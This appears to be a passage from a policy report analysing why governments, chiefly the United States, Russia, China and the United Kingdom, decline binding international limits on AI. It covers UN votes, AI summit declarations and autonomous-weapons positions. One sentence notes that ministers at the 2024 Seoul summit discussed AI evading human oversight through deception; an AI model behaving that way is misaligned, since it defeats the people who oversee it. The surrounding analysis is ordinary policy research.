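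The American and Russian positions on UN bodies were nearly opposite. Kratsios spoke at the Council without questioning its right to discuss AI, but his government soon voted against the scientific panel. Russia questioned that right but welcomed both the panel and the Dialogue, provided they respected state sovereignty. This was a condition for taking part, so it does not count as a sovereignty reason for declining.

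### China's support for a central UN role

China's executive vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, spoke immediately before Kratsios and did not reject any limits on AI. He called the Council's role in AI governance "indispensable" and wanted the UN as a whole to have a central role. At first reading, this seems the opposite of the American position.

It is less clear whether this amounts to accepting limits on China. Ma came closest to accepting a limit when he said it was essential to keep AI under human control and to prevent the emergence of lethal autonomous weapons that operate "without human intervention". He did not ask for a treaty, but asked all countries, "major countries in particular", to take a prudent and responsible approach, which each would judge for itself. China also abstained on the autonomous weapons resolutions of 2024 and 2025, although these only organised more discussion.

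His clearest demands were about other countries' conduct. He opposed decoupling, cutting supply chains and "high fences around a small yard", a phrase for American restrictions on exports of advanced technology. China's own promises were to provide assistance, including 200 training and capacity programmes for developing countries. He also wanted governance frameworks "based on broad consensus". If that means consensus in the strict UN sense, China could block any rule it disliked.

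The speech does not rule out a binding instrument, and a government that wants the UN at the centre of AI governance is easier to bring to a negotiation than one that rejects the idea. But Ma did not mention inspection, enforcement or any legal obligation that China would take on. The speech is therefore evidence that China supports UN institutions for AI, but only weak evidence that it would accept being bound by them.

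### The American vote against the scientific panel

The Assembly voted on the panel's members on 12 February 2026. According to the Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026), 117 states voted in favour, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Russia, China and American allies in Europe and Asia were among those in favour.

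The US counsellor, Lauren Lovelace, gave three of the seven reasons: sovereignty, forum and innovation. According to the UN's account, she objected strongly "with sovereignty in mind" when she requested the recorded vote, and the Associated Press quotes her as saying that the United States would not "cede authority over AI to international bodies". Her forum reason was that both the panel and the Global Dialogue were a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate and competence. On innovation, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*, published by the UN's regional information centre (UNRIC), reports that she urged the UN to keep to peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid "rather than attempt to regulate or stifle" the technology's development.

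The panel only reports on research, so the objection was probably to what might come later, as with the objection to talks on military AI three months earlier. Other governments might, for instance, cite UN findings when they proposed rules. Lovelace's advice to stick to core missions offered less than it seemed to, because Kratsios had rejected international control in a Council debate on one of those missions, international peace and security.

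She also worried that "authoritarian regimes" might influence such bodies. This is close to a competition reason because it concerns rivals, but she did not say that the panel would cause the United States to lose its lead. Her concern had some basis, since the panel's 40 members included two Chinese experts and one Russian, though they also included two Americans. Guterres said that the members were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates after a review by two UN agencies and the UN's technology office.

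Lovelace called the selection non-transparent, but the Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries, welcomed the list. In the *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026), Uruguay's delegation said that the group had always wanted a transparent, inclusive and merit-based process. Ukraine said it abstained because it objected to the Russian member, Andrei Neznamov. Neither complaint fits any of the seven categories. The Associated Press reports no reason from Paraguay.

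The vote did not delay the institutions. Assembly members met on 19 June for a briefing on the panel, recorded in the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), and the Global Dialogue met in Geneva in July. A state that opposes a consultative body can stay out of it or argue inside it, but it cannot stop the others from meeting.

President Trump then presented the American position to the Assembly himself on 22 September 2026. AFP's *Trump rejects international regulation of AI* (2026) reports that he also said the US government would from then on use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and that he hoped the rest of the world would do the same.

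The speech counts as declining, but it adds no entries to the table below because coding any reasons for the rejection would require the president's exact words. The new name may matter to the argument over definitions. Researchers generally use "superintelligence" for systems far beyond human ability. If a major government applies the word to all AI, negotiators will have to ask whether a proposed limit on superintelligence covers a few future systems or every chatbot in use. The new name made the term less clear, but American delegations had not so far cited unclear terms as a reason to refuse UN work on AI.

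### Russia's draft in the Second Committee

Two months later Russia, now on the other side of the procedural argument, brought a draft on AI governance to the Second Committee, with Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua as co-sponsors. According to Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026), the text had 13 points and left out military uses. It included a commitment to respect and protect human rights throughout the life cycle of AI systems, although Russia had opposed references to human rights law in the resolution on military AI a year earlier. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) adds that the draft affirmed the UN's role in bringing countries together on AI for development and dealt with support for the panel and the Dialogue.

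The committee approved it by 79 votes to 57. Reports differ on the abstentions. Kommersant and *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), from the state outlet Sputnik, give 42, while EconoTimes, citing the UN's press release, gives 47. With 47 abstentions, 183 states took part, the same number as for a draft on sand and dust storms at the same meeting and one fewer than for a trade draft. The trade draft also drew 47 abstentions, so someone could have copied that number from the wrong vote. Still, 47 is somewhat more likely, because it is attributed to the UN and fits the turnout for the other drafts. With either figure, fewer than half of the states that took part supported the text.

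The objections to the draft that EconoTimes reported were mostly about procedure. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, said that the draft departed from an earlier commitment and was an attempt to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before that process had discussed the substance. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly procedural. The United Kingdom said the vote showed that the text lacked consensus. Japan, Norway, Paraguay and Switzerland voted against the draft, but EconoTimes gave no reasons for their votes.

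All of these reasons concern the forum. The British one is the most doubtful because it could mean that Russia should not have forced a vote on a divided committee, or it could simply describe the result. A stricter reader would leave it out.

The United States raised a new objection, saying that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches over others. This complaint about neutrality fits none of the seven categories. It is also much milder than the February statement, even though the draft gave the UN a larger role than the panel did. However, this account comes from a one-sentence news summary that may have left out other objections, so the lack of any mention of sovereignty is weak evidence that the United States had softened its position.

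Russia replied that its draft did not create duplicate processes. Its delegates had earlier accused the sponsors of the autonomous weapons resolutions of duplicating work by opening a parallel track. They had also defended consensus in Geneva but were now content to win with a plurality. Western governments had reversed their position too, since most of them had voted for new UN discussions on military AI in 2025 over Russia's objection that suitable bodies already existed. Whether a government calls a new process duplicative seems to depend a good deal on who wrote the draft.

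Kommersant quotes Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy envoy to the UN, as saying that Western states were trying to postpone important decisions and covering their position with various tricks. Sputnik reports that he saw this especially in discussions on sharing technology and on development aid. He may be right that these states had reasons beyond procedure, since the list of co-sponsors alone would have put some governments off. But the same suspicion applies equally to Russia's earlier procedural objections, and a count of public reasons has to record both sets of objections as stated.

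Two other votes suggest that the procedural complaint was real for at least some states. Mexico voted in favour but asked for respect for the mandates the Assembly had given the panel and the Dialogue, a concern close to the EU's. Zambia abstained because poorer countries had no secure funding to take a meaningful part in the second Dialogue, so its objection was to being left out of governance.

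At the same meeting, the committee decided 12 of its 13 texts by recorded vote. The United States also opposed the trade draft, saying that such matters belonged in the World Trade Organization rather than the Assembly, and the dust storm draft, because it referred to meetings in Tehran. Only three states voted against each of these two drafts. The 57 votes against the AI draft therefore reflect much wider opposition than the usual American resistance to UN texts. The plenary was due to consider the AI draft in December 2026.

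Russia had less success in keeping AI out of the Security Council. Cyberattacks were the first subject it had wanted other bodies to handle. Yet in the week of the committee vote, a Microsoft executive told the Council that attackers now typically need less than 24 hours to turn a newly found security weakness into a working attack, EconoTimes reports.

### Entries from these speeches and votes

| Government and occasion | What it did | Entries |
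|---|---|---|
| United States, Security Council, 2025 | Rejected centralised international control | Sovereignty, innovation |
| Russia, Security Council, 2025 | Opposed handling AI in the Council | Definition, forum |
| United States, scientific panel, 2026 | Voted against | Sovereignty, innovation, forum |
| European Union (Ireland speaking), Second Committee, 2026 | Opposed the draft | Forum |
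| Canada, Australia and New Zealand (joint statement), Second Committee, 2026 | Opposed the draft | Forum, once for each government |
| United Kingdom, Second Committee, 2026 | Opposed the draft | Forum |
| United States, Second Committee, 2026 | Opposed the draft | None of the seven |

Joint statements are counted as they were for the explanations of vote on autonomous weapons, with one entry for each government that both declined and joined the statement, so Canada's speech counts as three. The European Union counts once, as a bloc with a single speaker, because counting its members separately could add 27 forum entries from one short speech and outnumber all the others. This gives 12 entries, of which seven are forum, two sovereignty, two innovation and one definition. If Canada's speech also counted once, forum would have five of ten.

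In the speeches and votes covered here, no government gave competition as a reason for declining binding limits, although the subject came up. The Greek prime minister came closest when he told the Council that malign actors were racing ahead and that his side also had to invest in defensive uses of AI. But he did not reject any limits, and he asked for new international mechanisms in the same speech. South Korea's president said that nobody could realistically reverse technological progress "like the Luddites", which sounds like an argument about innovation, but he went on to call for common global norms.

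### Governments that asked for rules

Most speakers in the Council debate wanted more international governance, but few said what a binding rule would contain. Panama's foreign minister, among the clearest, called the lack of regulation a systemic risk and asked for an international framework covering AI development and deployment, with effective human control, traceable systems and protection against misuse. Cambodia wanted a dedicated AI body under the Secretary-General.

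Morocco made the proposal that would carry the most legal force. It suggested that the Security Council consider an approach like its resolution 1540 to keep AI capabilities from terrorists and other non-state groups. That resolution, adopted in 2004 under Chapter VII of the Charter, requires every state to keep weapons of mass destruction from these groups. A version for AI would bind all UN members at once, without a treaty to ratify. It would not restrict governments' own use of AI, which might make it easier for the permanent members to accept.

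On weapons, Portugal supported a treaty banning lethal autonomous systems, and Pakistan said that states should prohibit applications without meaningful human control. The last speaker of the day asked governments to redouble their efforts towards a prohibition. The UN transcript lists him as Lithuania's representative, but he cited a report by Liechtenstein and almost certainly represented that country. The error would affect a count of positions by government.

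Such speeches do not always predict how a government will vote. Poland's president said the Security Council could lead in developing rules for AI in armed conflict and enforce standards limiting its use against humans. Later that autumn, Poland abstained on the autonomous weapons resolution, which called for far less.

Bengio told the Council that countries may not trust each other, so agreements on AI have to be verifiable, and that this needs technical advances in software and hardware, on which work was under way. A government looking for grounds to refuse the red lines he wanted could easily have argued that the means of verifying them were unfinished, but neither Kratsios nor Russia's representative did. Among those who wanted rules, Panama asked for independent auditing of AI systems, but its minister did not say who would do the auditing or whether governments would have to open their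 own systems to it.

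## Refusals to sign at the AI summits

No AI summit from Bletchley in November 2023 to New Delhi in February 2026 offered governments a binding text, so refusing to sign did not mean rejecting a treaty. Refusals are still useful evidence of a government's attitude to international rules, because signing would have required so little of it.

The table below also covers the parallel military series, called Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM).

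| Summit | Text | Signatories | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 (military) | Call to Action | About 60 states | Signed | Signed |
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Seoul Ministerial Statement | 27 countries and the EU | Signed | Did not sign |
| Seoul, September 2024 (military) | Blueprint for Action | 61 states | Signed | Did not sign |
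| Paris, February 2025 | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | Did not sign | Signed |
| A Coruña, February 2026 (military) | Pathways to Action | 35 states on the day, 45 later | Did not sign | Did not sign |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Delhi Declaration | 86 countries and two organisations at first | Signed | Signed |

The United States signed both Seoul texts but refused to sign in Paris, while China signed neither Seoul text but did sign in Paris.

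### The two Seoul meetings of 2024

Seoul hosted a summit in each series within four months, so "the Seoul summit" can mean either. The AI Seoul Summit of 21 and 22 May followed up on Bletchley. According to *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian Department of Industry, 2024), ten countries and the EU signed a leaders' declaration on the first day, and 27 countries and the EU signed a ministerial statement on the second. The ministers discussed risks including AI that helps people acquire chemical or biological weapons and AI that evades human oversight through deception.

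The Independent reports that China took part in the AI Seoul Summit talks but did not sign the ministerial statement. The opening of the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) lists every signatory, and China is not among them. Neither source gives China's reason, so this counts as declining without a stated reason. It is the weakest case in this section, because a missing name does not show whether China objected to the wording. China probably did not decline because of a general objection to AI safety declarations, since it had signed one at Bletchley six months earlier.

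The military summit took place on 9 and 10 September 2024. *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2024) reports that more than 90 states attended the ministerial meeting and 61 supported the Blueprint for Action. In the blueprint, responsible use means complying with international law, holding humans accountable, making systems reliable and explainable, and keeping humans appropriately involved.

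China was among roughly 30 states that sent a representative but did not support the blueprint for military AI use, according to Lee's *Sixty countries endorse 'blueprint' for AI use in military; China opts out*. The organisers did not invite Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine, according to DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use*, so its absence does not count as declining.

The next day, journalists asked the Chinese foreign ministry about the summit. Its spokesperson, Mao Ning, replied that China had sent a delegation and explained its principles, and she pointed to President Xi Jinping's initiative on AI governance. Fox News (2024) reports that she did not say why China had withheld its support. *Chinese delegation elaborates on China's principles of AI governance at summit* (2024), in the state-run Global Times, gives a similar account, in which Mao calls for consensus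 through dialogue and for an "open, just and effective mechanism on security governance" but does not explain what was wrong with the blueprint.

Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*, a preview of the next summit in the series, says China objected mainly to the language on nuclear weapons. According to GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* (2024), governments pledged to "maintain human control and involvement" for all actions concerning the use of nuclear weapons. The explanation is plausible, but the count excludes it because it comes from outside analysts.

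Other nuclear-armed states accepted that clause. The United States, the United Kingdom and France supported the blueprint, but a year later they voted against the UN draft on AI in nuclear command systems. They may have found the principle easier to accept in a summit document they had helped shape than in a resolution that made demands of them.

### What the Paris statement asked for

France hosted the AI Action Summit on 10 and 11 February 2025. Its final statement (AI Action Summit, 2025) lists six priorities, including wider access to AI, innovation without market concentration, sustainability "for people and the planet" and coordination in international governance. The signatories were 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission, though the total is often misreported as 60 countries.

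The paragraph on governance is weak even by the standards of summit declarations. Signatories recognise the need for "inclusive multistakeholder dialogues" and for a "global reflection" covering safety, sustainable development, innovation, human rights, gender equality, linguistic diversity and several other subjects. They take note of discussions elsewhere and reaffirm their commitment to the UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue, which they had already agreed to in the UN's 2024 Global Digital Compact.

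Some coverage made the statement sound stronger than it was. The Law Gazette quotes a passage saying that "a strong, inclusive global governance framework for AI must be established", but the published statement contains no such passage. The difference affects how to read the refusals, because rejecting a global framework would go much further than rejecting a global reflection.

The refusals by the United Kingdom and the United States drew the most attention. The Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh writes in a RUSI commentary, *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, that several other countries from the Bletchley process also refused, but does not name them. Six of the 27 countries that signed the Seoul ministerial statement are missing from the Paris list: Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye, the United Kingdom and the United States. The first four may have refused or may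 not have signed in time, so the count of refusals does not include them.

### The British reasons

The best primary text for the British position is a July 2025 letter to Lord Effingham, who had asked in the House of Lords why the government had not signed. In it, Twycross (2025), the minister for gambling and heritage, said the United Kingdom "agreed with much of the Leaders' Declaration" and had signed separate agreements at the summit on sustainability and cybersecurity. However, the government felt that the declaration "did not provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security and the challenge AI poses to it".

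These sentences repeat almost word for word what a government spokesperson told the press on the day of the refusal, as quoted in the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Five months later, after a parliamentary question, the government had given no further detail. The letter confirms that this was the official reason but does not specify which part of the governance paragraph was unclear or what the government would have written instead.

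Both complaints are accurate. The statement does not specify which institution should govern what or what any government should do differently, and it never mentions national security. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC that it was "difficult to pinpoint" what in the statement the government disagreed with. His remark is consistent with the official explanation, because the government objected to what the statement left out.

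Downing Street gave another explanation on the day. According to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns* (2025), a spokesman said the declaration did not reflect British policy positions on "opportunity and security". "Opportunity" suggests a concern about innovation, but he did not say the declaration would slow it, and one of the declaration's six priorities was to make innovation thrive. He also denied that the decision had anything to do with the United States. UKAI, a trade body for AI companies, welcomed the refusal partly because it kept open the chance to work closely with American partners. Pleasing the United States may have been a motive, but the government did not give it as a reason.

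### Whether "practical clarity" is a definition reason

One can easily argue that the British complaint counts as a definition reason, because the government refused to sign a text and publicly called it unclear. Belarus has a definition entry for an equally unspecific complaint about a UN draft.

Unlike Belarus's comments, which were about concepts, the British complaint was about how global governance would work in practice and what governments would do about security threats, so defining terms would not have resolved it.

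The two objections also reflect different aims. A government that objects to a definition usually fears that a loose term will later cover something it wants to keep doing, as Iran did when the UN drafts dropped "lethal" from their description of autonomous weapons, so a precise text is safer for it. The United Kingdom seems to have wanted a text that required more of its signatories, at least on security. Twycross added that British legislation on AI "must fit within a broader global approach to AI security", which is hard to read as opposition to international rules.

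This report therefore does not list the British refusal under the definition category. The United Kingdom's public complaint about national security does not fit any of the other six categories either. The government did not say that the declaration would weaken Britain against a rival, so the complaint does not count as a competition reason.

The United Kingdom signed the Delhi Declaration a year later, even though that text contained no concrete commitments. This raises some doubt about how much a lack of clarity mattered in its earlier refusal.

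### Vance's speech and the American refusal

The United States declined to give its reasons for not signing the summit statement, according to the Law Gazette. Most accounts explain the refusal by citing the speech that Vice President JD Vance gave at the summit on 11 February. The speech is good evidence of what the administration thought about regulating AI, but using it to explain the refusal is an inference, because in *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, Vance (2025) did not link any of his arguments to the statement.

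Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He made four main points: American AI would remain the "gold standard", and the United States wanted to be other countries' partner of choice; excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off"; AI had to stay free of ideological bias and censorship; and the administration would make sure AI created jobs and raised workers' productivity.

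US Vice President JD Vance's argument against regulation was plainly about innovation. He added that restricting AI now would unfairly benefit incumbents, and that when a "massive incumbent" asks for safety rules, governments should ask whom the rules would help. That is a sensible question to ask about costly licensing, but a poor argument against the Paris statement, whose signatories undertook to avoid market concentration.

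He also came closer than any other speaker discussed so far to giving competition as a reason not to sign. He said that the United States led in AI and planned to keep its lead. The future of AI, he said, was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety", but by building power plants and chip factories. This suggests that caution makes a country fall behind, although he did not say that an international agreement would.

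Vance's examples of "onerous international rules" were the Digital Services Act and the General Data Protection Regulation, EU laws that American companies must follow when they operate in Europe. He was objecting to another legislature's regulation of American firms, not to a treaty or a UN body. In the same speech he said that trust between partners required "international regulatory regimes" that foster AI rather than strangle it. So in early 2025 the administration was still open, at least rhetorically, to international rules that it considered favorable to AI.

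Other explanations for the refusal concern the statement's wording. RUSI's commentary cites a report in The Times that the United States had insisted the text not refer to existential risk, the environmental effects of AI or the United Nations. The final statement does not mention existential risk, but it has a passage on energy use and refers to the UN several times. If The Times was right, the hosts met one of the three demands, and a refusal would be unsurprising. The commentary also mentions widespread speculation that the language on diversity and inclusion was partly to blame. The American government did not publicly give either explanation.

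The American refusal therefore counts as having no stated reason. If Vance's speech were treated as the explanation, the reasons listed for it would be innovation and, less certainly, competition.

The Law Gazette suggests that Britain refused to sign because it thought the statement said too little, while the United States apparently thought it went too far. Britain's reason is official, but the American one is inferred. Still, the difference is a reason not to treat the countries that didn't sign as a bloc, since a stronger statement might have won Britain's signature but almost certainly not that of the United States.

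### The military summit in A Coruña

The third REAIM summit took place in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026. *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, 2026) reports that 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the outcome document on the day. The document's 20 principles include human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessments and robust testing. Governments would also share information about national oversight "where consistent with national security", which let each government decide how much to share.

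More governments joined later. *A Coruña Declaration* (Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) lists 45 names. China, India, Israel, Russia and the United States are not on the list, nor are Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which are among the NATO members most exposed to Russia.

Waldersee gives no official American or Chinese reason for staying out. Delegates told her that tension between the United States and its European allies, and uncertainty about where it would lead, had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. Yasmin Afina, a UN disarmament researcher who advised on the process, said some were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. Both observations are about unnamed governments, so this report does not include them as entries.

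The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want responsible restrictions but do not want to limit themselves in comparison with adversaries. This closely matches the competition reason, but the Netherlands signed and Brekelmans was explaining why the problem is hard, so his remark does not count as a reason for refusing. Earlier, at the Seoul summit, where he also supported the text, he had asked how to deal with the fact that "not everyone is complying", a concern close to a verification reason.

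The American absence fits a wider change of policy. Just Security points to a US military AI strategy from January 2026 that called for replacing "utopian idealism" with "hard-nosed realism". The United States had launched a declaration on responsible military AI in 2023 and set up working groups for it, but this process stopped after the change of administration in 2025. These changes, together with the American vote against the UN resolution on military AI, probably explain why Washington stayed out, though this is a guess about this particular text.

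China's absence is harder to explain. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, notes that the A Coruña document left out the need to keep human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. If the nuclear clause had been China's only objection in 2024, removing it should have made signing easier. Either China had other objections all along, or it had less reason to join once the United States lost interest.

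The Chinese and American refusals both count as declining without a stated reason.

The three military texts also provide a rough test of whether governments refuse to sign because texts are too vague. Each was more specific than the last, and support went from about 60 states to 61 and then to 45 at most. Giacomo Persi Paoli, another UN disarmament researcher, had warned in 2024 that going "too fast, too soon" could put many countries off. Too much else changed in 2026, including the loss of American leadership, to attribute the whole drop to the wording. But the figures don't suggest that more specific texts attract reluctant governments.

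### New Delhi

Two weeks later, at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, Michael Kratsios restated the position he had taken in the Security Council. "We totally reject global governance of AI," he said a day before the summit's declaration came out.

*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (Kratsios, 2026) contains a fuller version of the sovereignty reason than he gave at the UN. He argued that AI governance must serve the needs and interests of particular people, "and so it must be local". He told the other delegations that putting their own people first did not mean joining international efforts that were "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination". On this view, almost no international agreement is worth joining, because voluntary agreements are symbolic and binding ones sacrifice self-determination.

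Kratsios's case for local rules is strong for many everyday uses of AI. He said the administration favoured sector-specific rules and was working with legislators on a national framework to protect children, workers and intellectual property, and countries can reasonably differ on all of these. His case is weaker for the dangers that led to the Bletchley summit. RUSI's commentary points out that the organisers of the summit series wanted cooperation on risks that by their nature would probably cross borders. Kratsios called such risks "speculative" and did not say how local rules would deal with them if they turned out to be real.

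He also gave innovation reasons. He said that centralised control would hold back adoption, and that a policy focused on safety "inhibits a competitive ecosystem, entrenches incumbents, and isolates developing countries". "Competitive" refers here to competition between companies, so it does not count towards the competition category. His description of the American AI Action Plan as a strategy for "winning the AI race" does not count either, because he did not offer the race as a reason to reject global rules. His complaint that the UN's Global Dialogue maintained "a general atmosphere of fear" concerns the tone of the discussion rather than the choice of forum. The speech has two entries, sovereignty and innovation.

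The United States then signed the Delhi Declaration. On 21 February, AFP (2026) counted 86 countries and two international organisations as signatories. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) reports more than 90 signatories by March, including China, the EU and every member of the G7 group of large advanced economies. The signatories called secure, trustworthy and robust AI "foundational to building trust" but made no concrete commitments, and the initiatives they endorsed were voluntary.

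Brookings infers that Washington may be open to voluntary cooperation even while it rejects binding rules and new international bodies. This is probably right, but it does not explain why the United States refused the Paris statement, which was no more binding. The change of subject may help explain the different decision in Delhi. The Delhi text concentrated on spreading the benefits of AI, and Kratsios had come with financing programmes and a new volunteer corps to help other countries adopt American technology. The list of Delhi signatories is a poor guide to who accepts international limits, because it does not distinguish the United States from China or the EU.

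### "Innovation sovereignty" at the Pax Silica summit

In June 2026 the United States presented its own alternative, Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure the supply chain for chips and AI. According to the Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026), representatives of Japan, Israel, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom had signed the initiative's founding declaration with the United States in December 2025.

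At the initiative's second summit, in Washington on 25 June, Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg presented a Declaration on AI Opportunity. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) quotes him as saying that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction". He criticised "digital sovereignty", by which he meant the belief that a country should build and control every layer of its technology at home. He proposed "innovation sovereignty" instead, which he said was measured by "the ability to contribute to tomorrow's breakthroughs".

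Helberg was using "sovereignty" in an unusual sense. He described the threat to it as a state's own decision to spend money rebuilding what others already sell, rather than an international body. Decode39's *America's new tech doctrine is built around allies* summarises an essay he published two days earlier making the same case about wasteful duplication. The argument may well be sound economics, but it also suits a country whose companies sell the chips, cloud services and models that others would otherwise try to build.

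Christopher Landau, the deputy secretary of state, wanted to "dispel the myth of AI global governance" developing in organisations such as the UN and the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, which China had proposed. He attributed American strength to private companies and said that "no state-directed rival can keep pace" when the United States and its partners give their companies free rein.

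The two speeches together support one entry, for innovation. They do not support a sovereignty entry, despite the slogan, because neither official said that global governance would take decisions away from states. Landau's remark about rivals expressed confidence in the American model, not a fear that the country would lose its lead if it accepted limits. His reference to the UN is not a forum reason, because he dismissed global governance in either organisation and did not say it belonged elsewhere.

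He also said more than 20 countries supported the AI Opportunity initiative. So the administration did not object to international declarations on AI that encouraged development and came from a group it had chosen.

### Entries from the summits

| Government and occasion | What it did | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| China, AI Seoul Summit, May 2024 | Did not sign the ministerial statement | No stated reason |
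| China, military AI summit in Seoul, September 2024 | Did not support the blueprint | No stated reason |
| United Kingdom, Paris, 2025 | Refused to sign | None of the seven |
| United States, Paris, 2025 | Refused to sign | No stated reason |
| China, A Coruña, 2026 | Did not sign | No stated reason |
| United States, A Coruña, 2026 | Did not sign | No stated reason |
| United States, New Delhi, 2026 | Signed, but rejected global governance | Sovereignty, innovation |
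| United States, Pax Silica summit, 2026 | Rejected global governance | Innovation |

The eight occasions yield only three entries, all American and none for a refusal to sign. A more generous reading would raise the total to seven by adding a definition entry for the United Kingdom, innovation and competition entries for Vance's speech, and a forum entry for Landau's. All four additions would require reading more into a statement than the speaker said.

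AI summits have no equivalent of the UN's explanation of vote, so a government can simply leave its name off the list of signatories, as China did three times.

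## Written positions on an autonomous weapons treaty

The UN Secretary-General asked governments for their views on autonomous weapons in 2024 and on military AI in 2025. Klare and Liang (2024) report in *Guterres Calls for Autonomous Weapons Controls* that 47 of the 58 submissions from states and groups of states in 2024 supported some form of prohibition or regulation. The written arguments against a binding instrument come mainly from Russia, the United States and Israel, while India objects to particular limits.

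These governments took different positions. In 2024 Russia saw no "convincing reasons" for immediate restrictions or bans. Israel called existing law sufficient and warned against policy initiatives outside Geneva, but did not explicitly reject a treaty. The Biden administration repeated that the time was not right for negotiations, but left open whether the law had gaps. In a 2025 reply on military AI, the Trump administration promised to "resist efforts to create restrictions that would stymie legitimate innovation".

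India accepted more than any of the other governments. In its working paper of 16 May 2025, *Emerging Technologies in the area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, it supported a prohibition on using fully autonomous lethal weapons that cannot comply with the law of armed conflict. It resisted through the conditions it set, above all its definition of such a weapon.

### Which weapons the key terms would cover

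A government cannot tell which of its weapons a ban would make illegal until it knows what the ban's central term means. The Phalanx, a naval gun that tracks and shoots down incoming missiles by itself, shows why this first step of the definition argument is sound. The table applies four governments' definitions to a Phalanx whose operator watches it and can stop it.

| Government | Weapons that count as autonomous | The Phalanx |
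|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | Those that, once activated, select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator | Included |
| Russia, 2024 | Fully autonomous unmanned systems, other than ordnance, that work without any involvement of the operator | Probably excluded |
| India, 2025 | Lethal systems for use against humans, with no human carrying out or supervising the identification, selection or engagement of targets | Excluded |
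| China, 2018 and 2022 | Lethal systems that act without human control throughout, cannot be stopped, kill indiscriminately and learn beyond human expectations | Excluded |

The United States says it wrote its definition of autonomous weapons to describe systems like the Phalanx, which militaries have used for decades. A broad definition does little harm in a Pentagon directive on which projects need senior approval, but a ban that used it would outlaw much of a navy's missile defence.

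The narrower definitions exempt weapons already in service. Russia opposed putting existing "highly automated" systems in a special category for restrictions. India wanted to exclude all uncrewed vehicles, as well as weapons in use with a human "in the loop" (taking part in the decision) or "on the loop" (supervising it). Read literally, Russia's phrase "other than ordnance" would also exclude a munition that circles an area and picks its own target, which is close to what many people think of as an autonomous weapon.

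Governments also disagree about the word "lethal". Israel insisted on keeping it, while India called it "a contested term" in its *Statements/Interventions during the First Session of GGE on LAWS* (2025), a collection of its delegates' remarks in Geneva that March. India considers a weapon lethal only if its makers designed it to have a lethal effect and its users then employ it that way. Under that definition, nobody could be certain whether the treaty covered a weapon until someone had used it, so a ban on building such weapons would have nothing to apply to. This fits India's other demand, that the rules cover how armies use a weapon and not how engineers develop it.

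Carnegie Endowment's *Understanding the Global Debate on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2024) traces the disagreement over the meaning of "autonomous" to different interpretations of a weapon's autonomous and cognitive capabilities, its intent, and the degree of human control or supervision. India calls autonomy a continuum, which is probably right, but a treaty still has to set a threshold.

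### "Meaningful human control"

Many supporters of a treaty want it to require a certain kind of human involvement rather than define autonomy in technical terms. According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), more than 70 states at the March 2026 session in Geneva backed a binding standard of "meaningful human control" or "context-appropriate human judgment and control".

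The governments resisting a human control standard gave different reasons. Russia wrote in 2024 that such categories "have no general relation to law" and only politicise the discussion. Israel argued that no rule of international law requires human control as such, although control can help an army follow existing rules. India's delegate said that "control" and "judgement" were both subjective and that it was unclear how to quantify them, but asked the group to delete "control" and keep "judgement".

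The United States made the most developed argument in its 2024 submission, which distinguished control over a weapon from judgement about using force. An operator who approves every strike by reflex has full control but exercises hardly any judgement. Conversely, an automatic system on some American aircraft takes control from the pilot to prevent a crash, which is what the pilot would want. On this argument, a treaty that required control might require the wrong thing.

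This is a good objection to the word "control", but the American alternative is about as vague. Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", and according to the submission, "appropriate" is deliberately flexible. A year later the United States rejected "vague new standards, such as for 'meaningful human control'". The Pentagon decides for itself what is appropriate, but under a treaty other states could argue about what counts as meaningful.

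The Lieber Institute reports that in March 2026 the American delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care". The article doubts that flexible standards would survive a long war. It cites reports that Israeli operators in Gaza spent about 20 seconds on each target suggested by an AI system called Lavender. Such a brief review closely resembles the reflexive approval that the United States itself had described as too little judgement. The American standard sets no minimum review time, but neither does "meaningful human control" without further rules.

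### Whether definitions have to come first

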